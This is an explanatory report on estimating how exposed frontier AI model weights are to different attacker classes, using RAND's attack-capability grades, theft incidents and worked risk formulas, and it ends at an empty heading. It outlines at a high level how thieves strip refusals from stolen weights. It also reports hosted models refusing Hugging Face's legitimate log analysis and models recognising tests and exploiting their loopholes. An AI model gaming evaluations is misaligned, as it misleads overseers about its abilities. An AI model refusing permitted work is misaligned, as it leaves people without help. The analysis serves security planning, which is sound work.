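# Judging the exposure of a frontier AI model separately for each class of attacker

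## What it means for a model to be exposed to some attackers and not others

The exposure of an AI model is the probability that a given class of attacker has, or could get at will, a working copy of the model without its developer's safeguards. An attacker class is a group of possible misusers with similar resources and aims, such as lone actors, criminal groups or the top state intelligence services. Developers of the most capable ("frontier") models try to prevent theft, but defences that stop a fraud ring may not stop a foreign intelligence service. The risk of misuse depends heavily on who might have the model, and a single verdict of "secure" or "insecure" leaves that out.

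A model can be exposed to the best intelligence services but not to a lone attacker. Suppose a developer sells access to its best model over the internet but never releases the model itself. Its security staff think they can keep out amateurs and criminals, but they doubt they could keep out the best intelligence services, so for planning they assume those services have a copy. A lone attacker with only a laptop can reach the model only by opening an account, and every request then passes through the developer's filters.

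### Why a stolen copy runs without safeguards

A thief would want the file containing a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model without its developer. RAND (2024), the American research organisation, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but put the computing cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. Besides the weights and computing power, the thief needs only the architecture, the structure of the model before training begins. RAND considered the architecture harder to protect than the weights, and a thief might work it out from the weights themselves. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of how the US government would cope with AI-related threats, quotes a more guarded claim that in some cases,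 though not all, the weights would let a malicious actor use the full model at a tiny fraction of its training cost.

Safeguards are the refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans that limit misuse while the developer runs the model. Most of them don't apply to a stolen copy. Filters and monitoring are separate programs on the developer's servers, and a ban works only on someone who needs an account. A stolen copy still has its refusals, because training put them into the weights, but the thief can train them out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) lists the methods that people already use on open-weight models, which anyone may download: retraining the model for a harmful purpose, undoing its earlier safety training, and deleting the parts of the code that block harmful uses. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, adds that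 a thief could then redistribute the unconstrained version at scale. The developer cannot recall or patch such a copy.

A thief who strips a model of its safeguards gains only the abilities the model already has, which may fall short of what the thief hoped for. For that reason, some developers now filter dangerous material out of the training data. According to Bengio and colleagues, such filtering can resist malicious retraining ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards, though the model may also lose some useful abilities.

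An incident in July 2026 showed the difference between using a hosted model and holding a copy. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download, was investigating a break-in by an AI agent and wanted a model to read the attack logs. *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* (James, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus, which run only as hosted services, refused. Elcomsoft's *An AI agent broke into Hugging Face* explains that the logs contained real attack commands and working exploits, and the providers' guardrails could not distinguish an investigator from an intruder. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, which answered the requests on Hugging Face's own hardware. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) adds that no attacker data left the company's systems. An attacker with a private copy would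 have the same privacy, and no provider would see the requests.

Misuse through the developer's own service is different because the developer can see the requests, block some of them and close the account. Bengio and colleagues found that attackers still get past these defences at a high rate. So the lone actor in the example does pose a risk, but the developer can monitor and reduce it.

Even when criminals steal access to a hosted model, the provider keeps some control, because the victim can cancel a stolen credential, which is impossible with a stolen model file. In "LLMjacking", criminals steal a company's login credentials for a hosted model and resell the use of it. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports figures from Google's incident responders of more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a day, and up to $1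 million at some organisations before those organisations cut the thieves off.

### Two all-or-nothing answers and a graded one

Treating a model as secure until someone shows that it was stolen can leave an attacker who already has the weights out of the risk estimate. In the example, this common approach counts the intelligence service only as a possible customer, subject to the same filters as everyone else. If the service has the weights, those filters do not restrict it, and the estimate leaves out the risk from the only attacker in that position. The approach does have advantages, since it relies on evidence, does not hold a developer responsible for a loss that nobody has seen, and gives the safeguards full credit.

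The opposite policy is to count any model with inadequate security as released to everyone, because files are easy to copy. A thief can leak, sell or lose what it took, and the next holder can do the same. Bengio and colleagues lend this some support, writing that stolen closed weights would pose risks similar to those of open-weight models, potentially with none of the mitigations, and that closed models are more capable on average. A cautious planner might well prefer to err on this side.

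But in the example, the error would lead the planner to assume that the lone actor has a copy, though he has no known way of getting one, and to count every harm he might do with it. The policy also removes the reason for defences that work against most people. RAND observes that once a developer has made a model public, securing particular copies no longer has any value. That is true of a real release but not of a model that one or two intelligence services may hold, because the filters on the public service and the security that stops ordinary criminals still keep the model from nearly everyone who might misuse it.

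The alternative is to give each attacker class its own answer. In a later report on protecting the research insights behind AI models, RAND asks what it would take to secure a given asset against an adversary of a given capability. To judge exposure, a planner takes the existing security as given and asks which adversaries they should assume have got through. For the example model, the answer might be "almost certainly" for the top intelligence services, "probably not" for organised criminals and "almost certainly not" for the lone actor. RAND's five grades of attacker, from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable states, provide a scale for such answers.

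A model's exposure to one class of attacker affects its exposure to the others, which is the strongest argument for the "released to everyone" policy. If an intelligence service holds the weights, the model's exposure to a lone actor has to include the chance that he gets a copy second-hand, through onward transfer. The classes would merge, and the cautious planner would be right, if onward transfer were quick and almost certain, but they would stay separate for as long as the model mattered if it were rare. The disagreement between the graded answer and the cautious one is largely about how likely onward transfer is, a factual question that depends on how thieves behave and how well they guard what they stole.

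### Why looking for a theft does not settle it

A developer could avoid this guesswork if it could check whether anyone had taken the weights. It can often detect a clumsy thief, because frontier models fill terabytes of storage, and RAND notes that their size makes unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. The best thieves are much harder to detect. According to RAND, most advanced intruders stay inside a network for years before anyone discovers them, and many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A count of detected thefts will therefore be too low, especially for the most capable attackers. Developers also lack the classified threat intelligence that governments hold, as Bengio and colleagues point out.

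A search that finds no sign of theft is much stronger evidence against a past theft by a clumsy attacker than by a skilled one. Suppose, for illustration, that before the search a planner puts the chance of a past theft at 50 percent for each attacker. The developer would notice a theft by the clumsy attacker nine times in ten, and one by the skilled attacker one time in ten. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the clumsy attacker has the weights drops to about 9 percent, while the chance that the skilled attacker has them drops only to about 47 percent.

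Expert judgement has to fill the gap, but the specialists whom RAND consulted agreed far less about what the stronger attackers could do, where that judgement matters most, than about the weaker ones. There is less dispute about the overall picture. *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, says that frontier laboratories are not protected against nation states that make them a priority target. It also recalls that a Google engineer took more than 500 documents on chip design. The engineer was an insider with legitimate access and did not break in.

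### The record of confirmed thefts

As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights. RAND wrote in 2024 that a leading model had irretrievably leaked once, and arguably twice, citing press reports about a language model from Meta in March 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Both statements can be true if leaks are distinct from thefts. The distinction matters for judging exposure because a leak onto the open internet exposes a model to every class of attacker at once, while a quiet theft at first exposes it only to the thief.

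The closest thing to a confirmed weight theft since then happened in autumn 2026 at Fireworks AI, which runs models for other firms and is not a frontier developer. On 6 October, Fireworks discovered that someone was using its internal credentials without authority. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) reports that when the company issued its first public notice on 9 October, it had found no sign that the intruder had reached account or model data. On 24 October, intruders got in again through an outside cloud provider and ran their own program on the company's development machines. On 9 November, Fireworks told customers that the early October breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, according to *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (Claims Journal, 2026). *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026) describes the incomplete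 models as incomplete model weights.

This was not the theft of a frontier model, since the weights were unfinished and belonged to customers, and none of these accounts shows that the intruders took anything they could run. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public confirmation that finished weights have been stolen from a frontier developer. Still, the case gives reason to be cautious about a clean report. It took a month and an outside forensic team to get from "no sign" to "incomplete models", and Fireworks attributed the early October breach to a criminal group that was after money. A state service, with strong reasons to stay hidden, would probably leave less for investigators to find. The route of the second intrusion also matters, because a model is only as well protected as the least secure place that stores a copy, and that place may belong to a supplier.

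### What the word "exposed" commits a planner to

Calling the example model exposed to the top intelligence services means assuming, for planning purposes, that they have a copy or could get one at will. It does not mean that a theft has been found, and it does not accuse any particular service. A model can therefore be exposed on the day it finishes training, before anyone has tried to take it. The assumption should weaken when security improves and strengthen when there is forensic evidence of theft. A year without an alarm should also weaken it, but by less if the attacker would have been hard to detect.

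Exposure does not measure harm. One concept that connects access to risk is uplift, which is how much a model raises an actor's chance of success compared with working without it. Uplift depends on both the model and the actor, so the same model may help a novice a great deal and a state laboratory hardly at all.

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what other available models and tools already create. Bengio and colleagues caution that this risk is hard to estimate, and that a series of releases can greatly increase total risk even if each one adds an acceptable amount.

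In the example, the intelligence service has the unfiltered copy, but it also has specialists, money and time, and could have succeeded at many tasks without the model. It may want the weights for espionage or to save its own country's developers years of work, and have no use for the indiscriminate attack that a lone actor might want to carry out. The lone actor could gain far more from an unfiltered model but does not have one. Treating the model as released to everyone would assume an attacker with the service's access and the lone actor's motives and large uplift. Such an attacker would exist only if a copy passed from the service to the lone actor.

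## RAND's scale of who could steal a model

The attacker classes now in common use come from RAND's report on weight theft, *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024). The report divides attacks into five grades of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and pairs each with a security level, SL1 to SL5, meant to stop it. The grade depends on the people, time and money put into a single operation, and on what the attacker already had in place.

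| Grade | People | Time | Budget | Already in place | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional skill | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing | SL1: likely stops them |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | SL2: likely stops most |
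| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with fewer resources | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure, or an insider's legitimate access | SL3: likely stops them |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources | SL4: likely stops most |
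| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | SL5: could plausibly stop most |

The figures are rough ceilings, and each grade includes the abilities of the grades below it. Money is only a small part of the difference between criminals at OC3 and states at OC4. The budget rises tenfold between those grades, compared with a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3 and again from OC4 to OC5. An OC4 attacker also has the help of a government, which can give its operatives legal cover and intercept communications.

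The security levels are cumulative too. At SL2, a developer keeps the weights on servers and off laptops. At SL3, employees who work with the weights must go through software that makes copying difficult. SL4 adds hardware limits on how fast data can leave, and SL5 puts the weights on a completely isolated network except when they are in production use. The number of independent layers of defence rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Even so, RAND says that an SL3 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, but only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them.

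### How the experts scored 38 routes to the weights

To work out which defences each level needs, Nevo and colleagues listed 38 attack vectors, or routes to the weights, from out-of-date software to bribery and armed break-in. They interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government security specialists, about how feasible each route was for each grade of attacker. The scores run from 1, a chance of success of up to 20 percent, to 5, a chance of more than 80 percent, in steps of 20 percentage points.

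The experts judged the chance that one operation would succeed against an average technology company with only SL1 protection, not the chance of stealing a frontier model. They counted the attack as a success if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if more steps remained. Where a route involved beating a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, they assumed the company had that defence. Each score is for whichever attacker in the grade is best at that route.

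| Route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving staff | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing staff or gaining their cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Using a large stock of software flaws unknown to the makers | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Eavesdropping and wiretaps | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting an agent hired by the developer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Reaching a network with no outside connection | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

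A crime syndicate can deceive or bribe staff about as well as a routine state operation can. States are better at attacks that need long preparation or official powers, such as wiretaps and planted employees. Isolated networks protect fairly well against all attackers below OC5.

Of the 38 routes, none score 4 or 5 for OC1, two do for OC2, 13 for OC3, 18 for OC4 and 29 for OC5. Against a poorly defended company, a strong criminal group already has many good options, and a routine state operation has only a few more. The gap between them matters more once the company has closed the common routes. Eight routes score 1 for every grade up to OC3 and higher from OC4 upwards. Under RAND's scheme, a developer building only to SL3 does not need to defend against those eight, but a state can still use them.

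### Reading a security level as an exposure profile

A planner can use a developer's security level to list which attackers to assume have the model. If the developer is at SL3, the planner treats the model as roughly protected from OC1 to OC3 and exposed to OC4 and OC5. The model is exposed to more attackers than in the earlier example, where the developer doubted only that it could keep out the best intelligence services. OC4 includes ordinary operations by many foreign intelligence agencies, and RAND estimates that each of the top cyber powers can run more than 100 such operations a year.

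The scores describe single attempts, but exposure depends on all the attempts a class makes. Suppose one OC4 operation has a 5 percent chance of obtaining the weights. If 20 such operations were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent. Real attempts are not independent, since a developer that catches one may block the next. Even so, a low score for one operation can still mean high exposure to the class.

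The profile also has to be based on the least protected copy of the model. Nevo and colleagues stress that heavy spending on one kind of defence doesn't make up for a gap in another, so a company with many SL4 measures but a forgotten copy on an ordinary server is not at SL4.

OC3 groups attackers with very different aims, which makes it the hardest grade to use for estimating misuse. It includes extortion gangs, well-funded terrorist organisations, industrial spies and disgruntled employees because defending against them costs about the same. A gang may want a ransom and a spy may want a competing product, while a terrorist group may want to use the model to kill people. A planner who cares about what happens after a theft should split the grade by aim. Insiders also need their own estimate, since they may already have access that an outside group would spend months trying to get.

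### How far to trust the profile

The scores are expert judgements, and the experts disagreed widely about state attackers. Their views ranged from thinking that SL3 measures are enough to stop everyone to thinking that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. If the first view is right, a developer at SL3 has little exposure to the top services, but if the second is right, any that try will almost certainly succeed.

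Professional background may explain part of this split. For RAND's 2026 follow-up, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues consulted 20 experts about protecting research ideas. Some with a background in conventional cybersecurity questioned whether advanced physical protections, such as shielding against stray electronic signals, were worth the cost. Most of those from the intelligence community thought these protections were essential against states. That is some reason to lean towards the pessimists, who are more likely to know how states operate. Nevo and colleagues also thought their scores were more likely to understate the threat than to overstate it, partly because states use methods that nobody outside has discovered. The scores date from 2024, and AI tools that help weaker attackers could have raised the lower grades since then.

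A second difficulty is that the grades describe operations, not organisations. An intelligence agency may run a hundred OC4 operations in a year and very few at OC5. A skilled criminal group that attacks thousands of companies indiscriminately is working at OC2, even if it could mount a more capable attack on a single target. So a planner has to judge what kind of operation a country would mount against this developer, rather than look up a grade for the country. RAND's analysis also mostly assumes that the attacker is a foreign state working in secret. A developer would be harder to protect if its own government were prepared to use its powers against domestic companies.

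Jeffrey Ladish, who once worked on security at Anthropic, argued in a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, that advanced state attackers can break into almost any target but must choose which ones carefully. Each time they use an unknown software flaw, they risk revealing it, and finding a new one can cost millions of dollars. In his example, SL4 might be enough for a company ranked 400th on a state's list of targets.

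The leading AI developers probably rank much higher as targets. Ladish expected top states to make them a priority, and attacking them may cost a state less than it appears, because the state can reuse tools and access it has already paid for. Rationing therefore protects a small developer, or the owner of an outdated model, more than it protects the developer of the best model.

OC5 doesn't fit neatly with the idea that an exposed model is one an attacker has or could get at will, because stealing a copy could take years of work and one of a state's few top-priority operations. For OC5, it makes sense to estimate separately whether the state will try and whether it would succeed. If the chance of a serious attempt were 60 percent and the chance of that attempt succeeding were 80 percent, the chance of a theft would be 48 percent. Assuming that the state has the model would then be a cautious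 planning rule but a poor description of what has probably happened.

### When the thief takes the ideas

A developer can guard its weights well and still lose the knowledge needed to build a similar model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this knowledge "algorithmic insights", meaning the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. They kept the OC grades, listed 44 attack vectors, and defined five separate security levels for insights. A company might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2.

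Insights are harder to protect than weights because they are small and scattered. Weights can stay on a few guarded servers, but a researcher can give away an important technique in a short conversation. The experts rated several routes, including exposed passwords and former employees, as feasible even for OC1. The main remedy is compartmentalisation, dividing up the research so that few people know all of it. At the highest level, this could involve travel restrictions and living quarters on site.

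The value of a stolen idea depends much more on who has it than the value of stolen weights does. A stolen training method is useful only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to apply it, so a large state could gain a great deal and a lone actor usually very little. But some techniques for improving a finished model need few resources, and a small team could apply them to an open-weight model. Someone who can't use an idea might also sell it to someone who can. A planner who looks only at the security of the weights may therefore underestimate what a well-resourced state could soon have.

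### Which level the leading developers have reached

Public estimates put the leading developers at about SL3. In early 2024, Ladish made what he called an informed guess that most were between SL2 and SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 analysis, describes their security as broadly equivalent to SL3, enough to disrupt criminal syndicates and insiders but not nation states. The two estimates suggest that security improved somewhat over those two years.

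Neither estimate rests on a published audit. Developers have good reasons to keep the details of their defences private, so outsiders have to infer the level from policies, incidents and conversations. *AI Security Priorities*, which drew on the views of industry and government specialists, ranks protocols for auditing the security of AI companies among the field's ten greatest needs. Even an estimate of SL3 may be too high. The 2026 analysis also reports that in April an unauthorised group reached an unreleased Anthropic model through a contractor's access. Gaining use of a model is different from taking its weights, but an SL3 developer is supposed to have secured access through contractors.

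### Whether anyone can reach SL5

In 2024, Nevo and colleagues at RAND wrote that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible". They judged that no one could yet protect an internet-connected model from the most capable attackers. They thought the missing measures might take five years to develop and put in place, and would probably require help from the national security community.

Since then, a non-profit group called the SL5 Task Force has begun to specify what a developer would have to build. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), came out in March 2026 and treats OC5 operations as the main threat. It describes a network with no connection to the outside world, used for developing, training and internally using models. Within that network, the weights stay in "weight enclaves", each in a single facility, where only approved and signed code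 can run. Nobody may enter the most sensitive areas alone.

The enclaves also have a physical limit on outgoing data, meant to prevent theft even if every other defence fails. If the weights fill two terabytes and the limit is one gigabyte a day, a thief with full control of the machines inside would need about five and a half years to send the weights out. Larger transfers must travel on encrypted drives, which could make it impractical to train one model across distant sites. The experts RAND consulted in 2024 argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought them ineffective and very damaging to legitimate work.

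An isolated network can't serve customers over the internet, so a model that a developer sells access to needs a different kind of protection. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes purpose-built facilities for running finished models, with hardware that lets data flow in only one direction. Operators would have to accept limited connectivity and fixed software. Unless a developer builds something similar, its unreleased model could be at SL5 while the model it sells is still exposed to states.

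Ladish replies to the pessimists that the problem is hard and expensive but needs no fundamental new science. That seems more plausible for theft than for the draft standard as a whole. Thiergart and colleagues also want to stop attackers from sabotaging models through poisoned training data, and they say that detecting such data reliably will require research breakthroughs. Even for theft, developers depend on chipmakers, who need years to add some of the protections that the standard calls for and current AI chips lack.

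The larger obstacle to SL5 may be funding. Ladish guessed that it could take about a third of an AI company's budget, which would put a company at a disadvantage if it alone paid. Sella Nevo, the lead author of the 2024 report, agrees that the market won't solve this. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo calls for government-owned data centres costing tens of billions of dollars, starting with small pilots, and for quarterly test attacks led by US intelligence and military cyber agencies. Companies may also need the government's help to vet staff. Thiergart and colleagues describe their vetting scheme as the closest private companies can get to government clearance, but leave open whether it would be enough.

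*AI Security Priorities* also supports joint public and private investment. Three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI developers, and they disclose that the firm could profit from the recommendations. The specialists consulted for the paper gave their top ranking to a different measure, a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI. Deterrence would reduce exposure by making a serious attempt less likely, even if an attempt remained just as likely to succeed.

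The optimists and pessimists disagree less about timing than they seem to. Five years from RAND's report is 2029, and the Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. MATS, a research training programme, reports that the Task Force is already prototyping mock SL5 data centres with frontier developers. Until such facilities are running, a planner should keep assuming that the strongest states can steal the leading models, and later improvements won't protect weights that have already been stolen.

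## A worked estimate of misuse risk from one stolen model

To turn exposure into an estimate of harm, a planner has to combine it with what each attacker class wants and could already do. One way is to give each class three numbers:

- **e** is the class's exposure.
- **m** is the number of serious attempts at a given harm that the class would make each year if it had the model.
- **u** is the model's uplift for a single attempt.

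Multiplying the three gives each class's contribution, and adding the contributions gives the total:

added successful attacks per year = sum over classes of (e × m × u)

When the total is very small, it also approximates the probability of an extra successful attack in a given year. The total covers only copies without safeguards, so misuse through the developer's own service needs a separate estimate. For now, every successful attack counts as equally harmful.

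The formula adapts an older one. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Danger Zone*, a review of more than 60 articles and reports, finds that the literature on terrorism risk generally treats risk as a function of threat, vulnerability and consequence. Here m corresponds roughly to threat and u to the part of vulnerability that the model changes. The formula adds exposure because an attacker has to get hold of a model to benefit from it.

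### A weapon that states could already build

Take a known weapon that a capable government could produce without AI. The table uses invented numbers, purely for illustration.

| Attacker class | e | m | u | Added risk per year | Added risk if every class had the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top states | 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Criminal groups | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.00001 | 0.0005 |
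| Lone actors | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.00005 | 0.005 |
| Total | | | | 0.00007 | 0.00551 |

In this example, the top states certainly have the model, but they would attempt such an attack only once in a thousand years, and the model would raise their chance of success by one percentage point. Lone actors would attempt one every ten years, and the model would raise their chance of success by five percentage points, but there is only a 1 percent chance that they have it.

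The total is 0.00007 extra successful attacks a year, or about one every 14,000 years. Treating the model as released to everyone gives 0.00551, or about one every 180 years, which overestimates the risk by a factor of about 79. Wrongly assuming that no state has the model gives 0.00006, which underestimates the risk by only about 14 percent.

Separating the classes makes a large difference here because the class most likely to have the model is the least dangerous with it. Lone actors still account for five-sevenths of the total, so even a small error in their exposure matters. If their exposure were 2 percent instead of 1 percent, the total would rise to 0.00012.

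### If the states' copy reaches everyone

The first estimate leaves out onward transfer, the route by which some of the US National Security Agency's hacking tools spread. Suppose, again for illustration, that there is a 5 percent chance that the states' copy reaches everyone. A class's new exposure is its old exposure plus 5 percent of the chance that it would otherwise have lacked the model:

- criminal groups: 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.069
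- lone actors: 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0595

The total rises to about 0.00034 a year, nearly five times the estimate without transfer. States' own attacks still contribute only 0.00001, while the chance that they lose the copy adds about 0.00027. Almost all the harm from theft by a state therefore comes from what other people might do with the model. A planner who assumed that states lacked the model would now underestimate the total by a factor of nearly six.

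Even a 1.3 percent probability of onward transfer doubles the original total, and a 20 percent probability raises it to about 0.0012.

The figure of 0.00034 is an average weighted by probability. The copy has a 95 percent chance of not spreading, which leaves the risk at 0.00007 a year, and a 5 percent chance of spreading, which raises it to 0.00551. After a spread, the higher risk would last as long as the model still gave attackers an advantage. The planner also needs to say what period the 5 percent covers. If it is the chance in each year, the chance of a spread within five years is about 23 percent, and by then the expected risk is about 0.0013 a year.

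If theft by a state is not certain but has a 48 percent chance, as in the earlier OC5 example, the chance that a state steals the model and then loses it is 0.48 × 0.05, or 2.4 percent. The total risk of misuse then falls from 0.00034 to about 0.0002. Better security against states could therefore be worth paying for even if states would hardly ever use the weapon themselves, because it reduces the chance that a state gets a copy and then loses it.

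### A harm that needs a large programme

Some harms need laboratories, specialists and years of organised work, which a model can't supply to someone working alone. The numbers in the next table are again invented for illustration, and the table uses the original exposures, which leave out onward transfer.

| Attacker class | e | m | u | Added risk per year | Added risk if every class had the model |
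|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top states | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Criminal groups | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0000002 | 0.00001 |
| Lone actors | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.0000001 | 0.00001 |
| Total | | | | 0.0025003 | 0.00252 |

The two totals differ by less than 1 percent. Keeping the model from criminals and lone actors barely reduces the risk, because states already have it and are the class that could use it. Onward transfer also matters little, since a 5 percent chance of it adds only about 0.000001 a year to the estimate. The dangerous mistake is to assume that states lack the model, which would cut the estimate to 0.0000003, more than 8,000 times too low.

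The result also depends on how the planner defines the attacker classes. The "top states" class leaves out governments that could run a weapons programme but probably couldn't steal the weights. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, cites estimates that South Africa spent about $30 million on biological weapons and Iraq about $80 million, compared with $35 billion for the Soviet Union. A smaller programme could gain much more from a model than a large one.

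Suppose such states have an exposure of 0.05, would make 0.05 attempts a year, and would be 20 percentage points more likely to succeed with the model. Adding them to the table brings the total to 0.0030 with separate exposures and 0.0125 under full release. Full release is now about four times worse, so protecting the model from these states is valuable even though the top services already have it.

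### Which inputs decide the result

Within a class, doubling e, m or u has the same effect, because the formula multiplies them. But the planner may know some of them much better than others. Exposure cannot exceed 1, while the number of attempts has no upper limit and may be very hard to observe. Righetti gives a low rating to the public evidence on how many people would attempt an attack, and notes that national security agencies may have private data.

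The harm done by each successful attack can also change the answer. Suppose that in the known-weapon case, a state's successful attack does 100 times as much damage as anyone else's. If a lone actor's success counts as one unit of harm, the expected harm is 0.00106 units a year with separate exposures and 0.0065 under full release. The ratio between them falls from 79 to about 6. It is simple to give each class its own harm figure, but a single large figure may then dominate the result.

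The formula also leaves out attacks that happen only because the model makes an attacker more willing to try. A state might become more willing if the model made an attack cheaper or easier to deny. Suppose top states would make 0.0005 attempts a year without the model and 0.001 with it, and half of their attempts would succeed even without the model's help. The extra attempts add 0.00025 successes a year, 25 times what uplift alone adds for states. To include them, the planner can add a second term for each class, equal to exposure times the extra attempts times the chance of success without the model.

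Errors in the three inputs may also be correlated. If a model is more capable than its developer believes, its uplift is higher than estimated, and thieves may also want it more and attackers may be keener to use it. One neglected server may make theft easier for several classes of attacker at once.

If the inputs tend to be too high or too low together, the average risk is higher, even when each input is right on average. For example, suppose each of the three inputs for lone actors in the known-weapon case is equally likely to be 0.2 or 1.8 times its stated value. If the errors are independent, the expected contribution is still 0.00005. If all three inputs are always low together or high together, it is about 0.00015, nearly three times as much.

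Righetti's model shows a similar interaction. Raising the share of science graduates who could make a virus to 10 percent leaves expected deaths below 10,000 a year, and raising their willingness alone to one in a million leaves them below 33,000. Doing both raises expected deaths above 100,000 a year.

### Turning capability tests into uplift

Developers test what a model can do, but a test score is not a value for u. Someone has to estimate how much that ability would help a particular attacker, and whether other obstacles would still stop the attack. Righetti, a researcher at the AI policy organisation GovAI, did this for "lone wolf" attackers, meaning groups of up to five people, who might try to start an epidemic. The model multiplies six factors:

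1. the number of people with the education and money to try
2. the share who could make a virus in a laboratory
3. the share of those who could also overcome practical obstacles, such as detection
4. the share who would try in a given year
5. the chance that a release becomes an epidemic
6. the number of deaths if it does

Righetti bases the AI model's effect on two hypothetical test results. In a controlled trial, the model enables an extra 10 percent of science graduates to make an influenza virus. In a separate test, it helps them write attack plans that a panel of judges finds satisfactory. Righetti also assumes that such a model would double the success rate of biology PhDs and make graduates twice as willing to try.

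On these assumptions, the number of people able to make a virus rises about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the yearly chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, from 0.15 percent to about 1 percent. The risk rises less because Righetti assumes that the less qualified people, who make up most of the newly capable group, are less likely to try than the PhDs. Multiplying the central values gives biology PhDs roughly three-quarters of the risk without the model and about a fifth with it, so better AI also changes which class matters most.

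Righetti left out state programmes, partly because better-resourced actors may already be able to make such weapons, so a model might add little. That supports a low u for top states in the known-weapon case, but it is little help in estimating u for harms that even states can't yet cause.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), by Murray, Barrett and colleagues at the AI risk organisation SaferAI, offers a more general method. The researchers multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. They first use historical data to estimate the risk without AI. Then they show experts benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty and, for each one, ask in effect how likely a given step of the attack would be to succeed if the attacker's model could solve tasks up to that difficulty. A computer simulation combines the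 experts' ranges into a distribution of possible losses.

A companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs at OC1 to espionage at OC5. Using the AI capabilities of October 2025, it estimated that AI raised the risk in seven of the nine, and it found no consistent pattern of AI helping weak attackers more than strong ones. The planner therefore shouldn't assume that uplift always falls as an attacker's skill rises, and should estimate it separately for each kind of harm.

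Most of these cyber estimates came from language models simulating experts. Nine human experts also assessed only one of the scenarios, a ransomware attack on a small company. Their estimates of the increase in risk were much higher than the models' estimates, in places more than ten times as high. The human experts also disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which is another reason to treat m as the weakest of the three inputs.

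Neither GovAI's nor SaferAI's method estimates exposure. Righetti calculates the risk before safeguards, and the cyber study assumes attackers have full access to the model's dangerous abilities. Both therefore correspond to the full-release column in the tables, and a planner has to account for exposure separately. Righetti's central estimates imply that the model adds 0.9 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic. If lone actors had only a 1 percent chance of getting the model, the expected increase would be 0.009 points. With the 5 percent chance of onward transfer used above, it would be about 0.05 points.

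All these methods also need a clear description of the attacker. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that misuse tests often leave this out. Zhang proposes that testers specify the attacker's technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and available time before they begin. That would make it easier to match a test result to the uplift for the right class of attacker. It would help less with estimating the number of attempts, because none of the six attributes describes what the attacker wants.

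The tests may be misleading. Murray, Barrett and colleagues warn that if testers fail to bring out a model's full abilities, every risk estimate based on those tests will be too low. Bengio and colleagues report that this danger has grown because models now more often recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests.

### Whether the numbers are too precise

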